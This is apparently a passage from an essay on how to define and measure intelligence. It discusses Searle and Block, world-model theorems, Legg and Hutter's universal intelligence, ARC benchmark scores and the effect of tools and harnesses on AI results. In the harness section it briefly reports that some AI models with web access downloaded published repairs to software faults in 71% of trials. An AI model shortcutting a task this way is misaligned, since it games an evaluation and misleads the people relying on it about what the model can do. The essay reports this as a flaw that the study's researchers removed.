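The philosopher John Searle published a related argument in 1980, which *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) retells. A person who knows only English sits in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. Searle argues that neither the person nor the room as a whole understands Chinese.

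Searle's conclusion is much broader than Block's. Block objects to one way of producing replies and allows that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could be intelligent. Searle's argument applies to every program, because a person with enough time could follow any program's rules by hand. He held that understanding requires the causal powers of biological neurons. His argument is also about understanding, which a system might lack even if it solved problems well.

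The best-known response, the Systems Reply, is that the person is only one part of the system and the whole system understands Chinese. Choi objects that this reply gives no way to measure the understanding or say where it is, and looks at the rulebook instead. People can ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers. A finite book can't list the answers to infinitely many such questions, so it must contain a method for multiplying.

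Choi turns this into a measure called intelligence density:

log₂(number of independent outputs) ÷ length of the system's full description in bits.

A table of 1,024 different 10-bit answers scores 10 ÷ 10,240, or about 0.001. A table of about a million 20-bit answers scores about a millionth. A multiplication program stays the same length as the numbers get longer, so its score rises without limit. Choi says a system like this *knows* multiplication, while the tables only memorise it.

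The proof about the rulebook requires unlimited questions, but a judge can type only a limited number of digits in an hour. Choi accepts that the argument doesn't seem to rule out Block's table when conversations have a maximum length. Removing the time limit doesn't help much because, as Block remarks, no human could pass a five-hundred-year Turing test. Choi's density gives the table a very low score, but it measures the length of the system's description, which is a fact about what is inside the system.

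### Different mechanisms for the same ability

Many people resist defining intelligence by its mechanism because such definitions seem to favour whatever happens to go on in human heads. Barack and Jaegle (2022) make this objection precise in *Extended Intelligence*. A mechanism consists of particular parts that do particular things and are organised in a particular way. If intelligence were a mechanism, two people with differently organised brains would have different intelligences, even if they did equally well at everything. The same would be true of a person and an animal that were equally good at some task.

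A defender could say that intelligence is a mechanism described loosely, with most of the details left out. Barack and Jaegle reply that a loose description is not itself a mechanism, and that two systems that behave equally intelligently may not even share a loose description. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks.

This is a strong argument in principle against anyone who thinks that intelligence requires one particular mechanism. It doesn't count against Block's view, because he agrees with it. He imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them and enjoy their films, and then discover that their minds work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to decide that they are therefore not intelligent. He claims only that at least one kind of process, looking up stored replies, does not count as intelligence. He admits that he cannot say exactly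 what the lookup table lacks, beyond a certain "richness" that may involve general principles for learning and solving problems.

Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) go further than Barack and Jaegle, arguing in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* that a definition should mention only inputs and outputs. They compare this to black-box testing, in which engineers check what a product does without looking at how it works. They think definitions based on human or animal minds are as unsuitable for AI as a biologist's definition of swimming is for studying submarines.

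Someone who holds this view consistently can in principle answer Block by accepting that his machine is intelligent for an hour. Sritriratanarak and Garcia don't seem willing to do that. They write that a lookup table could choose the best output every time and still have no intelligence beyond its skill. They require a system to learn, have knowledge and reason. Following the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures how efficiently a system learns, they hold that skill at one task is not enough.

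It is hard to see how a black-box test could detect what the table lacks. If a judge says that his name is Pradeep and asks for it ten minutes later, a system that learns will remember it. Block's table will also answer correctly, because it has a separate branch for every name the judge could have typed. The same is true of anything else he might teach within the hour, since the table already includes a conversation in which he teaches it.

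### The good regulator theorem

Other researchers have approached the question from the opposite direction, by asking what a system must contain if it behaves well. The most famous answer comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They consider a system in some state S, a regulator that responds with R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. The best regulators are those that leave the least entropy in Z. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of these always responds to the same state in the same way, so that there is a mapping

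h: S → R.

The proof shows that randomness cannot help. The earlier heater turns eight equally likely kinds of weather into four room temperatures, leaving 2 bits of uncertainty. In weather 3, it switches on and the room reaches 19 °C. If it tossed a coin instead, the room would be at 15 °C half the time in that weather, and the total uncertainty would rise to 2.2 bits. In general, if a regulator's random choice leads to different outcomes, it can always reduce the entropy by favouring the more likely one. If the choice doesn't affect the outcome, it may as well always pick the same response.

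This is much weaker than the title suggests. The "model" is just a rule that assigns a response to each state. Both "on in weather 1 to 4, off in weather 5 to 8" and "always press the off button" count as models, though the second ignores the state of the light. Conant and Ashby also concede that some of the best regulators are not models, and say only that those are unnecessarily complex. The researcher John Wentworth, quoted in a comment on *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, thinks the title may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He says the claim is false if a model means a reconstruction of the system's variables and structure.

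In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a version that does cover every good regulator, but in which the model is partly the observer's interpretation. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. If we check once a minute, the room is always at 19 or 20 when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off. We can therefore interpret "on" as the thermostat's belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as its belief that the room is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change correctly with each new reading, although they are less precise than the reading.

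Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can always find beliefs like these in a system that keeps things within the desired limits. However, the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. The theorem covers both, so we can't tell which of the two a system resembles just from knowing that it regulates well.

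### What robust agents must know

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) make the strong assumption that an agent still makes good decisions after changes to its environment. They prove that a causal model can then be worked out from the agent's decisions. A causal model records which things affect which, and how strongly, so it can be used to predict what will happen when someone deliberately changes something.

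The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a program guesses whether a lawn is wet, and we want to know how often the lawn is wet when the sprinkler is off. Call this unknown probability p. We tell the program that someone will soak the lawn with a hose on a fraction q of mornings, chosen at random, and that the sprinkler will stay off on the others. The chance of a wet lawn is then q + (1 − q)p. A good program will guess "dry" when this is below one half and "wet" when it is above. If the program changes its guess at q = 3/8, then

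3/8 + (5/8)p = 1/2,

so p = 0.2. We can repeat the process with the sprinkler on, and the difference between the two results shows how much the sprinkler affects the lawn. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments, enough questions like this reveal every cause that bears on the agent's success. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered model is slightly wrong, and weak causal links may be missing from it.

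They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a particular treatment. A doctor who can make good decisions there without trial and error must already know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The proof relies on demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, although it can be told what has changed. Its decisions also must not affect the environment they are about, so the proof covers someone guessing whether the lawn is wet but not someone watering it. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof does not need this last assumption.

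### What general agents must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do allow the agent to act on its environment. They vary its goals instead of its conditions. A goal can have up to n steps, and the agent must achieve any such goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that one can then work out the environment's transition probabilities, meaning the chance P that a given action in a given state leads to some other state, just from what the agent chooses to do. The estimate P̂ satisfies

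|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an optimal agent and an event with a probability of 0.5, the largest possible error is 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.01 when n is 5,001. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the true probability is 0.01, the error can be 0.02 when n is 51, which is twice the probability.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, we could ask it to pull a lever 50 times and make a door open either at most k times or more than k times, choosing which at the start. If the door opens on 30% of pulls, a competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is small and switch to "at most k" at about k = 15, which we can divide by 50 to recover the 30%.

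Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can perform perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. They also tested their method for recovering a model from agents' choices in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model was still accurate on average.

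The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, that it can reach every state from every other, and that the probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) shows that an agent competent at only some tasks contains a model of only the corresponding part of the world.

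Together, the 2024 and 2025 results separate the two kinds of breadth that reach includes. Suppose an agent has always seen a barometer fall as the weather turns. It can pursue many goals without knowing which causes the other. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand, the agent needs to know that this won't cause a storm. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed conditions, which is close to Flint's robustness, requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one environment.

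These theorems do not settle the dispute with Block, because they recover a model from an agent's choices alone, whatever produces those choices. A gigantic table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would make the same choices, so the same model could be recovered from it. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Wide reach therefore guarantees that a system has certain information, but not that it has any particular mechanism.

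### Looking for a world model inside a network

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a criterion that depends on how a system makes its predictions, because perfect accuracy is not enough. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

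Under their definition, a network contains a world model if a simple calculation on its internal activity gives a simplified description of the world. For a robot vacuum cleaner, this could be the robot's position on a floor plan. Three further conditions rule out trivial cases:

- *Learned*: an equally simple calculation on the input would not give the same description. If the camera image already had the position printed in the corner, finding it inside the network would mean little.
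- *Emergent*: the description can't simply be read off the output. A network trained to report its position will obviously represent it.
- *Causal*: changing the internal description changes what the network does in the way the description predicts.

Their main example is a network that other researchers trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its artificial neurons turned out to track whether the reviewer was pleased, although nobody had trained the network to detect feelings. The network wrote positive reviews when the researchers fixed this neuron at 1 and negative ones when they fixed it at 0.

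The criterion also depends on someone's choice of which calculations count as simple. It covers only what the network represents about the present state of the world, so a network could pass the test of Li and colleagues and still plan badly. Richens and colleagues, by contrast, recover predictions about the effects of actions.

### Predicting failures outside the tested range

Li and colleagues look inside networks partly because the important question is often whether a system will keep performing well on inputs unlike those in the test. Suppose one program multiplies by the method children learn at school, and another looks up answers in a table that goes up to 99 × 99. The two do equally well on every problem in that range. Anyone who knows how they work can predict that the first will also multiply 100 by 7 and that the second will have no answer. A measure of reach would show the same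 difference, but only if the test included larger numbers.

Inspecting a mechanism can also show *how* a system will fail. Inspecting Block's machine, for example, would show that it will converse perfectly for an hour and then have nothing to type. Such predictions are most valuable when a test would be expensive or dangerous, or when nobody has thought of the conditions that will matter.

Predictions based on a mechanism are only as good as our understanding of it, and real networks are rarely as tidy as a multiplication program. Li and colleagues describe a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, but the network also relied on various brittle rules of thumb. Someone who had found only the representation would have expected the network to be more reliable than it was.

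None of this requires us to put the mechanism into the definition. An engineer can define a bridge's strength by the load it can carry and still inspect the steel to predict how it will hold up under an untried load. Similarly, we can define intelligence by reach and treat the mechanism as evidence of how far that reach extends. Block's machine is the one case this cannot accommodate, because its range is complete, with no untested conditions left to predict, and it still seems to have no intelligence of its own.

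## The case for defining intelligence by test scores

If intelligence is defined by test scores, an examiner can measure it by choosing tasks, deciding beforehand what counts as a right answer, and counting the right answers, without looking inside the system or working out what it wants. Methods for measuring reach are less developed. Levin has no set procedure for drawing a dog's cognitive light cone, Djordjevic measured adaptive reach in a toy task, and Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent in a 10 × 10 maze.

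Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that researchers misuse benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems with known answers), but he also explains why benchmarks have done so much for AI research. Every system faces the same problems, anyone can repeat the test, and each run costs little. Competitions built around shared benchmarks helped drive progress in image recognition and self-driving cars.

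Test results can also show that a test's designers were wrong. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles and games, had expected machines to need more moves than people even in games they eventually solved. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it reports that within six months of the test's launch, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. It is less clear what experiment would show that Levin drew the dog's outline too large, because researchers would first have to agree on how to tell a dog's goals from its habits.

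### How psychologists infer a general ability

In 1905 the psychologist Alfred Binet gave children 30 short tasks, such as counting coins and comparing weights, and found that the results predicted how well they did at school. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reports that modern intelligence tests are among the most stable and predictive tests in psychology. The usual explanation is that people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. Charles Spearman attributed this to a general factor, which psychologists call *g*.

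Suppose a large group of people takes three tests. Vocabulary scores correlate with arithmetic scores at 0.72 and with puzzle scores at 0.63, and arithmetic scores correlate with puzzle scores at 0.56. If a single factor produces all of these correlations, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their "loadings", which are their correlations with the factor. Loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for puzzles fit, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

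Three tests will often fit such a pattern whatever the truth is, so a fourth is needed to check it. If a memory test correlates with vocabulary at 0.54, its loading must be 0.6, which predicts correlations of 0.48 with arithmetic and 0.42 with puzzles. When predictions like these hold, one number per person summarises much of what the separate tests measure.

The correlations describe people, though, and may not hold for machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and Chollet thinks we can safely credit that person with a general ability to learn. We can't say the same of Deep Blue, because its engineers did the learning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that language models already beat the average person on IQ tests, yet nobody concludes that these models match people at everything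 else. At best, they argue, success on IQ puzzles correlates with a broader set of abilities in one species, humans.

Researchers could instead correlate scores across hundreds of AI models and extract a factor from the correlations. This factor would describe that group of models, many of which learned from much the same text, and might not fit a model built differently.

An IQ score also ranks a person only against other people. Legg and Hutter consider this a poor basis for measuring machines, whose performance could differ by many orders of magnitude and keeps changing as technology improves.

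### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter therefore looked for an absolute scale. They turned their phrase about achieving goals "in a wide range of environments" into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward.
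- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of their environments is a playground slide. In cycle k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^(−k) ÷ 16 or climb for no reward. After climbing, it slides down in the next cycle and earns the full 2^(−k) for that cycle. An agent that always rests collects a total of 1/16, which is its V. An agent that climbs whenever it can collects 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, but only an agent that looks two cycles ahead will see that climbing earns more.

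The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit needed to describe the environment μ, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. When a test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the right answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the next.

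Suppose only two environments existed. One is a game that pays for pressing a green button, which takes 2 bits to describe, and the other is chess, which takes 5. (Real descriptions are far longer.) Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. A chess program earns nothing in the button game and 1 at chess, while a simple learning program earns 0.8 and 0.2:

- chess program: 1/4 × 0 + 1/32 × 1 ≈ 0.031
- simple learner: 1/4 × 0.8 + 1/32 × 0.2 ≈ 0.206.

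The learner scores more than six times as high. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a program that only keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. AIXI considers every environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward.

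The length of the shortest program depends on the *reference machine* that runs it. On a machine with chess built in as a command, chess might take 2 bits and the button game 5. The chess program would then score 0.25 and the learner 0.075, which reverses their order. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the machine lengthens any description by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. But even 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, and someone has to decide which machines are reasonable.

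Nobody can calculate Υ exactly either. To be sure we had found the shortest program, we would need to know whether any shorter one eventually stops and gives the right output, and there is no general method for finding that out. Testers can only estimate Υ from a sample of environments.

Legg and Hutter answer that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although nobody can check for every possible pattern. If they had defined it as one that passes a particular list of checks, someone could have constructed a patterned sequence that passed them all. This argument is a good defence of the formula, but it counts against the stricter view that intelligence is what some particular test measures. The formula also lacks much of what made scores attractive, since two laboratories that sampled different environments could report different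 values for the same agent.

### How this differs from reach

The phrase "a wide range of environments" could easily describe reach, and Υ has nearly the same form as Djordjevic's adaptive reach. But Legg and Hutter include every computable environment and weight each one by its simplicity, while Djordjevic lets the user choose the environments and their weights.

Υ does not, however, measure how much of any one world an agent can affect. Because the total reward in an environment cannot exceed 1, an agent that keeps one room at 20 °C in a one-room environment can earn the same maximum reward as an agent that keeps a thousand rooms at 20 °C in a thousand-room environment. The thousand-room environment even counts for slightly less, because its description is a few bits longer. An agent that can do both jobs scores higher than an agent that can do only one, but the higher score comes from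 succeeding in another environment, regardless of its size.

Υ also doesn't measure how predictable an agent's rewards are within an environment. An agent that always earns 0.5 has the same V as one that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, though only the first agent's reward is predictable.

Legg and Hutter average a system's results over many environments so that luck matters very little. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and hands over each one if the player says "yes". Any sensible player will be saying "yes" by the thirteenth note, when the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say "no" and survive. Judging by that one result would credit the survivor with intelligence.

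### Chollet's objection

Chollet argues that high scores may reflect what developers put into a system, because with unlimited prior knowledge or training data they can give it as much skill at a task as they like. Suppose two programs reach the same chess rating, one after 500 games and the other after 50 million games with a library of openings that grandmasters wrote. We would still expect the first program to learn a new game sooner.

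Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a stated range of tasks. A system is more intelligent if it can generalize further beyond what it has encountered, starting with less built-in knowledge and less experience.

The objection also applies to reach. A robot may have a wide basin of attraction because its makers gave it a map of every valley. On Chollet's view, that range is a product of the makers' intelligence, much as Block credits the wit of his lookup table to its programmers. Chollet accepts that performance is the right thing to measure when people want a system only for a specific task. So a rescue team needs to know the robot's range before sending it into a mapped valley, but has more reason to ask how efficiently it learns if they expect to send it somewhere unmapped.

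Efficiency is harder to measure than skill, because the tester has to know what the system knew beforehand. That is a serious problem for models trained on much of the internet. Chollet therefore designed puzzles that need very little prior knowledge, roughly what people are born with, and made each one new to the solver. He called the collection the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC.

### Current ARC scores

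ARC's second version, ARC-AGI-2, also consists of puzzles on coloured grids. In the foundation's 2025 competition, the winning program solved 24% of the hidden puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, uses games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. People can solve all of the games. At first AI models could solve almost none, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. A few months later the best models scored as follows:

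| Model | Standard software | With the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard software lets a model keep only the notes it writes, while the providers' versions also keep its earlier reasoning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar increase for GPT-5.6. Scores are therefore comparable only when models are tested with the same software, and the foundation now publishes both figures.

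Clever engineering also helps smaller systems. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with an openly available model running offline on a single graphics card. The agents test guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions, then record in files which rules they have confirmed or ruled out. Frieder did no training on the test games and credits the result to many complementary choices in design and training, so the score still partly reflects the engineer's skill.

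The ARC-AGI-3 results answer only part of Chollet's question about efficiency, because they count only experience gained inside the game. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took, for each level, the median number of actions among those who finished it. GPT-6 Astra, with its provider's memory features, used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than that median. Chollet's definition also counts what a system brings to the game, and nobody has added up what Astra's training contributed, or what a lifetime of handling objects contributes to a person.

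ARC Prize does not say that Astra has general intelligence, and it said beforehand that a perfect score would not prove it. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive and says the key question is how robust the ability is.

The foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas. Replacing a test once machines have mastered it makes sense if the test is an instrument for measuring intelligence, just as a laboratory buys a new thermometer when the old one can't read above 100 °C. It makes much less sense if the score defines intelligence, because GPT-6.2 Astra would then have reached the maximum possible intelligence in December 2026, and no later system could exceed it.

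### Ten faculties instead of one score

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each system ten scores, one for each cognitive faculty. The work comes from Google DeepMind, and Shane Legg, who devised Υ with Hutter, is a co-author. Eight of the faculties are meant as building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once. The framework covers what a system can do and leaves open how.

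The protocol has three stages. First, testers give the system many different tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an outside body should check them. Next, the testers give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of these adults the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a "cognitive profile".

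A system that scores above the sample median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, while one that falls below it on even one faculty is likely to struggle in some of them. Burnell and colleagues want every score to come with an estimate of its uncertainty, partly because a model can give very different answers when asked the same question more than once.

They publish only hypothetical profiles, and they say there are still few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the better tests are public, they add, so models may have trained on them. Percentiles also have the problem Legg and Hutter saw in IQ. A pocket calculator and a supercomputer would both beat more than 99% of people at arithmetic, so the profile would show them as equals.

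### Equal scores and unequal work

Burnell and colleagues stress that their tests cannot replace trying a system out on the work it will do. Suppose two models tie on an index that averages many benchmarks. If an employer gives both the same tasks from its own business, and staff grade the results by the standard they expect of a colleague, one model might average 80% and the other 60%. That could happen if the job depends on something the benchmarks hardly test, such as noticing which of a hundred findings matters.

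Burnell and colleagues see the two kinds of testing as complementary. Scores on separate faculties can help explain why a model fails and how to improve it, while trials on real work can inform decisions about whether to deploy it and help predict its economic effects.

A gap like the one in the example would mean that the index had failed to measure a difference that matters a great deal to the employer. It wouldn't show that scoring is a mistake, because the employer's grades are also scores. Other kinds of score, including the length of task a system can finish and how often it succeeds on repeated tries, may have the same problem.

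### Whether any single number will do

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a reason to expect such gaps. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities far beyond any person's with mistakes that hardly any person would make. An image classifier may recognise objects under a huge range of conditions and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They think such a mistake does not show that the system has little intelligence, just as being fooled by an optical illusion does not show that a person has little intelligence.

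Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main argument is that there is no one correct way to divide all possible tasks into types or to decide how much each type matters. Giving a system one overall score requires doing both and adding up the results. Suppose system A scores 90 on language and 40 on vision, and system B scores 60 and 80. With equal weights, A gets 65 and B gets 70. If language counts for three quarters, A gets 77.5 and B gets 65. So, they argue, for any scale that puts a system at 3.56, another scale, about as plausible, gives it a very different score.

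We also can't settle the matter by using the tasks that people care about. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people fail at nearly everything in the deep sea or interstellar space, and that a dolphin could judge us very bad at echolocation.

Υ is the most serious attempt to avoid this problem. It weights tasks by their simplicity, so nobody has to decide how much chess should count relative to cooking. But how simple a task is depends on the reference machine, and in the example above, using a different machine reversed the ranking.

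The argument is weaker where abilities are strongly correlated. If every system that was good at language was equally good at vision, all weightings would produce the same order. This is roughly why one number works tolerably well for people, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a single scale loses less when the correlations are stronger. One system also ranks above another under any weighting if it does at least as well on every task and better on some, provided the tasks it does better on get some weight.

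These objections also apply to a single measure of reach. Suppose the heater works when it is between −10 and 20 °C outside, and a cooling unit without a heater works between 20 and 40 °C. If outdoor temperatures are spread evenly from −20 to 40 °C, the heater's adaptive reach is 0.5, as before, and the cooler's is 0.33. If they are spread evenly from 10 to 40 °C, the heater's is 0.33 and the cooler's is 0.67. The ranking depends on which range is chosen, and neither range is the true one. Measuring reach in bits doesn't remove the need to choose what counts, because seven useless switches would score higher than a panel that achieves what a person wants.

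Reach is better defined when the goal and the kind of disturbance are fixed. Suppose a heater keeps a room within a degree of 20 °C when the outdoor temperature is between −10 and 20 °C. Adding a cooling unit that extends the range to 35 °C plainly gives the system more reach of that kind, and the comparison requires no weighting. A score on one specified test is equally well defined. For both measures, the arbitrary choices arise when unlike things are combined into a total.

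Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. This is close to reach, so they object only to expressing intelligence as a single total. A defender of reach can accept this objection by reporting a profile instead, as Burnell and colleagues do for faculties, and stating the goal and range of conditions for each entry.

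## Does the measure describe the system, or its tools and the observer's choices?

Even when a profile includes a goal and a range of conditions for each entry, it is unclear whose ability the profile records. A king who can change millions of lives by signing an order affects far more of the world than a paralysed physicist who cannot communicate, but few people would conclude that the king is more intelligent. Similarly, a program that can search the internet and send messages affects more than an identical copy on a computer with no connection.

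### The same program with more switches

In the room that illustrated Ashby's law, eight equally likely kinds of weather give temperatures from 13 to 20 °C without heating. A program gets a correct forecast and always chooses the available setting that brings the room closest to 20 °C without going above it. At first the program has one switch, which adds 4 degrees. An engineer then connects a second switch that adds 2 degrees, and later a third that adds 1.

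| Switches | Possible room temperatures | Uncertainty left | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 to 20 °C | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| 4 degrees | 17, 18, 19, 20 °C | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 4 and 2 degrees | 19, 20 °C | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 4, 2 and 1 degrees | 20 °C | 0 bits | 3 bits |

On the coldest day, the program gets the room to 17 °C with one switch, 19 °C with two and 20 °C with three. Going from one switch to three triples its control from 1 bit to 3, although its code stays the same. Its empowerment also triples, because three switches give eight settings with eight different results. Moving a system can also change its empowerment. The agent on the grid had 5.9 bits in the open and 4.4 in a corner.

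*Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* separates two properties that these numbers combine. It uses "competence" for the ability to achieve goals, which depends partly on sensors, limbs, processing speed and memory. It reserves "intelligence" for the process by which a system builds and improves its models of the world. Most agents could achieve far fewer goals without their legs, but they would be no less intelligent. A company can be more competent than any of its employees partly because it has more hands and eyes, so its success alone does not make it a superintelligence.

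On this definition, intelligence makes no difference to results when a system already has the right models and nothing unusual happens, because the system would do just as well without the ability to learn. The essay also concedes that thinking is hard to separate from acting, because the same body does both.

### What tools do for AI models

AI models make good test cases because researchers can change the tools and leave the model alone. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHop*, asked models 1,011 multiple-choice questions about computer science papers. Each model started from one paper and had to follow citations to find the one or two others that held the answer. Three of the models also answered with no tools, and with every tool except keyword search:

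| Model | No tools | All except keyword search | All seven tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 18.3% | 53.3% | 56.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.7% | 54.8% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.3 codex | 48.6% | 79.3% | 82.5% |

With tools, DeepSeek-chat beat GPT-5.3 codex without them. Nobody should infer that it is the better model, since codex leads in every column.

More tools do not always help. In a small experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), four models estimated statistics on subjects such as salaries and health, with and without web search. Search raised the median error of Claude Sonnet by 140% and that of Gemini Pro by 77%. A search engine gives a model access to more information, but the model still has to judge when its own knowledge is better than what it finds.

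A tool can also change what the task tests. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, gave models real software faults to repair. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair in 71% of their trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the internet. Web access did give the models more reach if the goal was working software, but the results were little evidence of whether the models could have worked out the repair themselves.

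Their main experiment tested the effect of the *harness*, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and manages its memory. They ran seven models in three common harnesses and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. Switching harnesses changed the result on about 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Much of the apparent effect of a harness may therefore be chance.

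Other experiments have found larger effects. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on questions that require web research and file reading. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in its best harness than in its worst. That figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The worst harness also had different tools, so the gap is not due only to how the software organised the work.

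These results are compatible because taking away the only means of finding an answer makes a huge difference, as in the AgentHop experiment, while exchanging one adequate set of tools for another often makes little. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives some evidence that better models depend less on their harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, whereas the later Opus 4 and 4.5 stayed between 73.2% and 77.6%. Starace had predicted the same pattern, but found that on the harder questions, the most capable Claude model gained the most from a better harness.

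### Two replies to the objection about tools

A defender of reach can hold the tools fixed. If two programs get the same three switches and the same forecast, any difference in the results must come from the programs or from luck, and repeated trials can reduce the effect of luck. We normally compare two chess players this way, by having both start with the same pieces.

How systems rank may depend on which tools we choose. In Liu and Han's results, HY4-Preview solved an average of 25 of the 45 hardest tasks in a harness called mini-SWE-agent, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 20.5. In another harness, OpenCode, HY4-Preview averaged 22.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27. With so few tasks, chance may explain part of the reversal, but it shows why giving systems the same tools need not make the comparison fair.

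We could average over several harnesses. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculate how far this helps. Suppose testers have unlimited tasks of one kind and test every model in the same h harnesses. The reliability of a ranking of models is then

V_model ÷ (V_model + V_fit ÷ h).

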